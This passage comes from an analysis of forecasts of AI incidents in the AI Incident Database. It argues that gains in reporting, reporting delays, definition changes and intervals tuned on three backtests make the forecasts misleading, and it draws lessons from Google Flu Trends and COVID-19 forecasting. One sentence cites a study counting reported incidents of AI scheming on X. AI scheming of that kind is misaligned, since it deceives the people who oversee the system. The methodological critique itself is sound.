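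The tests also used later versions of the data than a forecaster would have had at the time, both for the model's input counts and for the totals for judging it.

| Year | Forecast | Total used in the test | Error | Early count | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 | −7% | 91 | 0% |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 | −19% | 123 | −2% |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 | −5% | 233 | −12% |

The early count for 2022 is Surfshark's from June 2023, and the other two are from the AI Index. The model seems to match these counts almost perfectly for the first two years and less closely for the third. This isn't a fair test either, because the model had been fitted to revised data.

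A simpler forecast shows how much those revisions matter. Suppose someone in early 2024 had expected the number of incidents to grow by the same percentage in 2024 as in 2023. The AI Index then implied 93 incidents for 2022 and 123 for 2023, which gives a forecast of 163 for 2024. With the revised totals of 98 and 149, the same method gives 227. The recorded total in the forecasters' data was 215, so the method comes close only with revised data that wasn't available in early 2024.

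The forecasters also tuned the prediction interval on the same three years. With a lower setting for the uncertainty in growth, the interval missed the 2023 total, so they raised the setting until the intervals covered all three years. They then described the result as well calibrated, but covering the years used for tuning does not show that the intervals would cover new years.

Three successes would be weak evidence even without the tuning. An interval that covers the true count only 70% of the time will still cover it three years in a row about a third of the time. The tests were also all one-year forecasts, so they can't show how accurate the model is over five years.

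### How artefacts pass through the model

The model has no term for the reporting probability, so any increase in reporting appears as growth in incidents. The forecast also extends this growth into the future, but growth from increased reporting cannot continue once most incidents are on record.

A forecast fitted to incident counts can exceed the number of events that happen. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each journalist has a 2% chance of covering an event. If 1,000 events happen every year and the number of journalists doubles each year, from 20 to 40 to 80, the recorded counts are 332, 554 and 801, an average growth of 55% a year. Extending that growth gives a forecast of 1,244 for the next year, when only 1,000 events will happen. With 160 journalists the recorded count would be 961, and after that it could rise by at most 39.

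AIID as a whole is probably far from this limit, since it records only a small share of AI harm. Some categories, such as fatal robotaxi crashes, may be close to it. Growth in recorded incidents could also stall well before the limit if AIID's few regular contributors run out of time.

Reporting delay has the opposite effect. It lowers the most recent counts, which the model weights most heavily, so a small shortfall in them can have a large effect on a forecast for 2030. The forecasters' totals for 2022 and 2024 are 98 and 215, which is growth of 48% a year. Extending that growth to 2030 gives about 2,270 incidents. If late reports raised the 2024 total by 20% to 258, growth would be 62% a year and the 2030 forecast would more than double to about 4,700. The team's model is less sensitive than this two-point calculation because it also uses earlier years.

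The year-to-date adjustment corrects for the remaining months of the year, but not fully for late entries. Suppose 83% of a year's incidents normally have dates in the first ten months, and AIID holds 250 such incidents at the end of October. The adjustment gives 250 ÷ 0.83, or about 301. But the 83% comes from past years, whose incidents have had much longer to enter the database. If AIID still lacked a fifth of the incidents from the first ten months, the right estimate would be about 377.

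The rule against declines partly hides the effect of reporting delay, because it stops an incomplete recent year from pulling the forecast down. But it would also hide a real improvement. No simulated total can fall during the forecast period, so the forecast is not evidence that a fall is unlikely.

A new definition can cause a single lasting jump in the count, which a regression may fit as steady growth. Suppose a database records 100 incidents a year for two years, then adopts a wider definition and records 150 a year for the next two. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the four counts implies growth of 18% a year. Five years after the last of those counts, the line reaches about 350, while the database is still recording 150.

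The change of slope at 2021 may be partly an artefact of how incidents were collected. AIID launched in 2020, so its editors had to search for most earlier incidents after the fact, while people could submit later ones as they happened. Records are therefore likely to be more complete from about 2021, even if incidents had grown at the same pace throughout. The slope after 2021 is also based on only three complete years, 2022 to 2024.

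Future changes could cause similar problems. MIT plans to reclassify every AIID incident with a new language model, which could shift incidents between the risk domains that the forecast uses. AIID's October 2026 guide allows several entries for one campaign, and new reporting laws may suddenly increase the number of known cases.

### If half of the growth is better reporting

The median forecast grows by a factor of 6.3 between 2025 and 2030. On a logarithmic scale that is 1.84, or 0.37 a year. If better reporting accounts for half of the logarithm, the number of events grows by:

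e^(1.84 ÷ 2) = e^0.92 ≈ 2.5

The reporting probability also grows by a factor of 2.5, and the two factors multiply to 6.3. Events would then increase by 20% a year instead of 44%. The next table shows how the result changes with the share of growth that comes from reporting.

| Share of log growth from reporting | Growth in events by 2030 | Events per year | Growth in reporting probability | Highest possible reporting probability in 2025 |
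|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 6.3 | +44% | × 1.0 | 100% |
| A quarter | × 4.0 | +32% | × 1.6 | 63% |
| Half | × 2.5 | +20% | × 2.5 | 40% |
| Three quarters | × 1.6 | +10% | × 4.0 | 25% |
| All | × 1.0 | 0% | × 6.3 | 16% |

The last column follows because a probability cannot exceed 100%. For example, if AIID already recorded more than 40% of incidents in 2025, the reporting probability could not grow by a factor of 2.5. For incidents in general, this limit is unlikely to rule out any of the rows.

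Nobody has measured how much of AIID's growth comes from increased reporting, but two narrower comparisons give an idea of what is plausible. In the study of AI scheming on X, incidents grew by a factor of 4.9 and related posts by 1.7, so general interest could account for about a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale. For chatbots and self-harm, AIID entries rose sixfold between 2024 and 2025, while estimated harm grew by a factor of about 1.7. On the same scale, reporting would account for about 70% of that growth, or just over half if only entries about individual people are counted. Both comparisons cover unusual subjects and short periods, so they don't justify using any particular share for the whole database.

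### What the forecasters acknowledge

The forecasters say that they predict recorded incidents and do not measure all AI harm. They list stable reporting and categories as assumptions, and they warn that the data may be biased because one person worked on half of the reports. They also note that growth would probably level off once people have fully adopted AI, although their model lets it continue indefinitely. They are less careful in their summary, where they predict an increase in "AI incidents" and recommend policies on that basis.

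They propose two corrections that would address some of these problems. The first is to estimate the reporting delay from AIID's weekly snapshots, which go back to March 2021, and add the missing incidents before fitting the model. The second is to use the volume of news, for instance from the GDELT database of world news, to estimate how much of the growth comes from detection.

The delay correction would be a clear improvement, although deliberate searches for old incidents make AIID's delays hard to predict. The media correction is riskier because news coverage also rises when harm rises. The forecasters expect the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act to increase recorded incidents at first by improving reporting. They expect the AI Act to reduce severe failures later, and a model with one growth rate cannot represent both effects.

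### Google Flu Trends

Disease forecasters have already tried to use public attention as a measure of harm. In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which estimated current flu activity in the United States from web searches. It was meant to be faster than the reports of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which arrived a week or two late. In *Nature*, Ginsberg and colleagues (2009) report that they compared 50 million common queries with the CDC's data on doctor visits for flu-like illness and chose the 45 that matched best. On data held back from the fitting, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

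The system then missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season, and Google revised the model. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., *Science*, 2014) found that the revised model's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the 2012–13 season, it estimated more than twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as the CDC reported.

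A common explanation for the errors was media alarm about flu, since healthy people also search for symptoms when flu is in the news. Lazer and colleagues accept that this may have contributed but argue that it cannot explain errors that lasted more than two years. They put more weight on Google's changes to its search engine, such as suggesting related searches, which could increase flu queries without any change in flu. The original fit was also fragile, because some queries will match by chance when there are 50 million to choose from and only 1,152 data points.

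Each of these problems has a counterpart in AI incident data. Media attention can raise the number of submissions, and a new classifier can change AIM's count much as a new search feature changed the number of flu queries. Three good backtests are much weaker evidence than the 0.97 correlation Google's model achieved before it went wrong.

Lazer and colleagues also found that three-week-old CDC data predicted current flu better than Flu Trends did, and that combining the two worked better than using either alone. Attention data can therefore be useful if forecasters keep checking it against a more reliable count. Flu researchers had the CDC's data for this, but most kinds of AI harm have no equivalent count.

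### COVID-19 case forecasts

Forecasts of COVID-19 cases drew on far more data than any AI incident forecast. *Challenges of COVID-19 case forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams. The teams forecast cases one to four weeks ahead and submitted their forecasts before the outcomes were known.

Most models did better than a simple baseline, and forecasts that combined several models generally did best. But the forecasts were least reliable when cases were changing quickly, which is when hospitals and governments most needed them. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the reported counts fell inside the 95% prediction intervals. Forecasters were far too confident, even though they were predicting only a few weeks ahead and had weekly data and constant feedback.

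Reported cases also depended on testing, so an accurate forecast of them could still give a poor picture of infections. And a forecaster who understood how infection was spreading could miss the reported count if testing changed.

The comparison is imperfect because an epidemic can reverse direction within weeks as people become immune or change their behaviour, while yearly AIID totals have so far moved more smoothly. But a forecast for 2030 has to cover five years of new AI systems, laws and editorial practices, and forecasters can check it against a new yearly total only once a year.

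### Requirements for a sound forecast

A forecaster should define the target precisely enough that people who disagree about AI risk would still agree on whether the forecast came true. "AI incidents in 2027" is not precise enough. The table lists what a forecaster would need to specify, with an example for AIID.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Incidents with an incident date in 2027 |
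| Database version | The first weekly snapshot after 31 March 2028 |
| Definition | AIID's guide of 1 October 2026, with later changes counted separately |
| Delay correction | Only incidents entered by 31 March 2028, compared with equally early counts for past years |
| Reporting scenarios | Separate forecasts for unchanged, moderately better and much better reporting |

The database version matters because, according to the AI Incident Database (AIID) site, users should not treat AIID as "a static data product". The site's calendar shows who submitted reports each day, so forecasters could use it to check whether a rise in the count coincides with more submissions from a few contributors.

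The forecast needs reporting scenarios because past counts don't show how much of the rise came from better reporting and how much from more events. The next table starts from the 362 incidents first counted for 2025 and shows the recorded count for 2030 under different assumptions.

| Growth in events | Reporting unchanged | Reporting probability × 1.5 | Reporting probability × 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
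| None | 362 | 543 | 905 |
| 20% a year | 901 | 1,351 | 2,252 |
| 45% a year | 2,320 | 3,480 | 5,801 |

If AIID records about 900 incidents for 2030, the number of events may have grown by 20% a year or not at all. A forecaster who publishes the whole table shows readers this uncertainty, which a single interval would hide. The forecaster should also say which column seems most likely and why. A control series or a mandatory reporting scheme could later help show which column was right.

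AIID's snapshots would also allow a better backtest. For each past date, a forecaster could fit the model only to the data that existed then and compare its forecast with a snapshot taken a fixed time later. Quarterly forecasts since March 2021 would give about 20 tests instead of three. The forecaster could tune the interval on the earlier tests and check it on the later ones, running the same simple baseline for comparison. Those tests would provide little evidence about accuracy in 2030, so a forecast that far ahead should have a much wider interval and allow for growth to slow or reverse.
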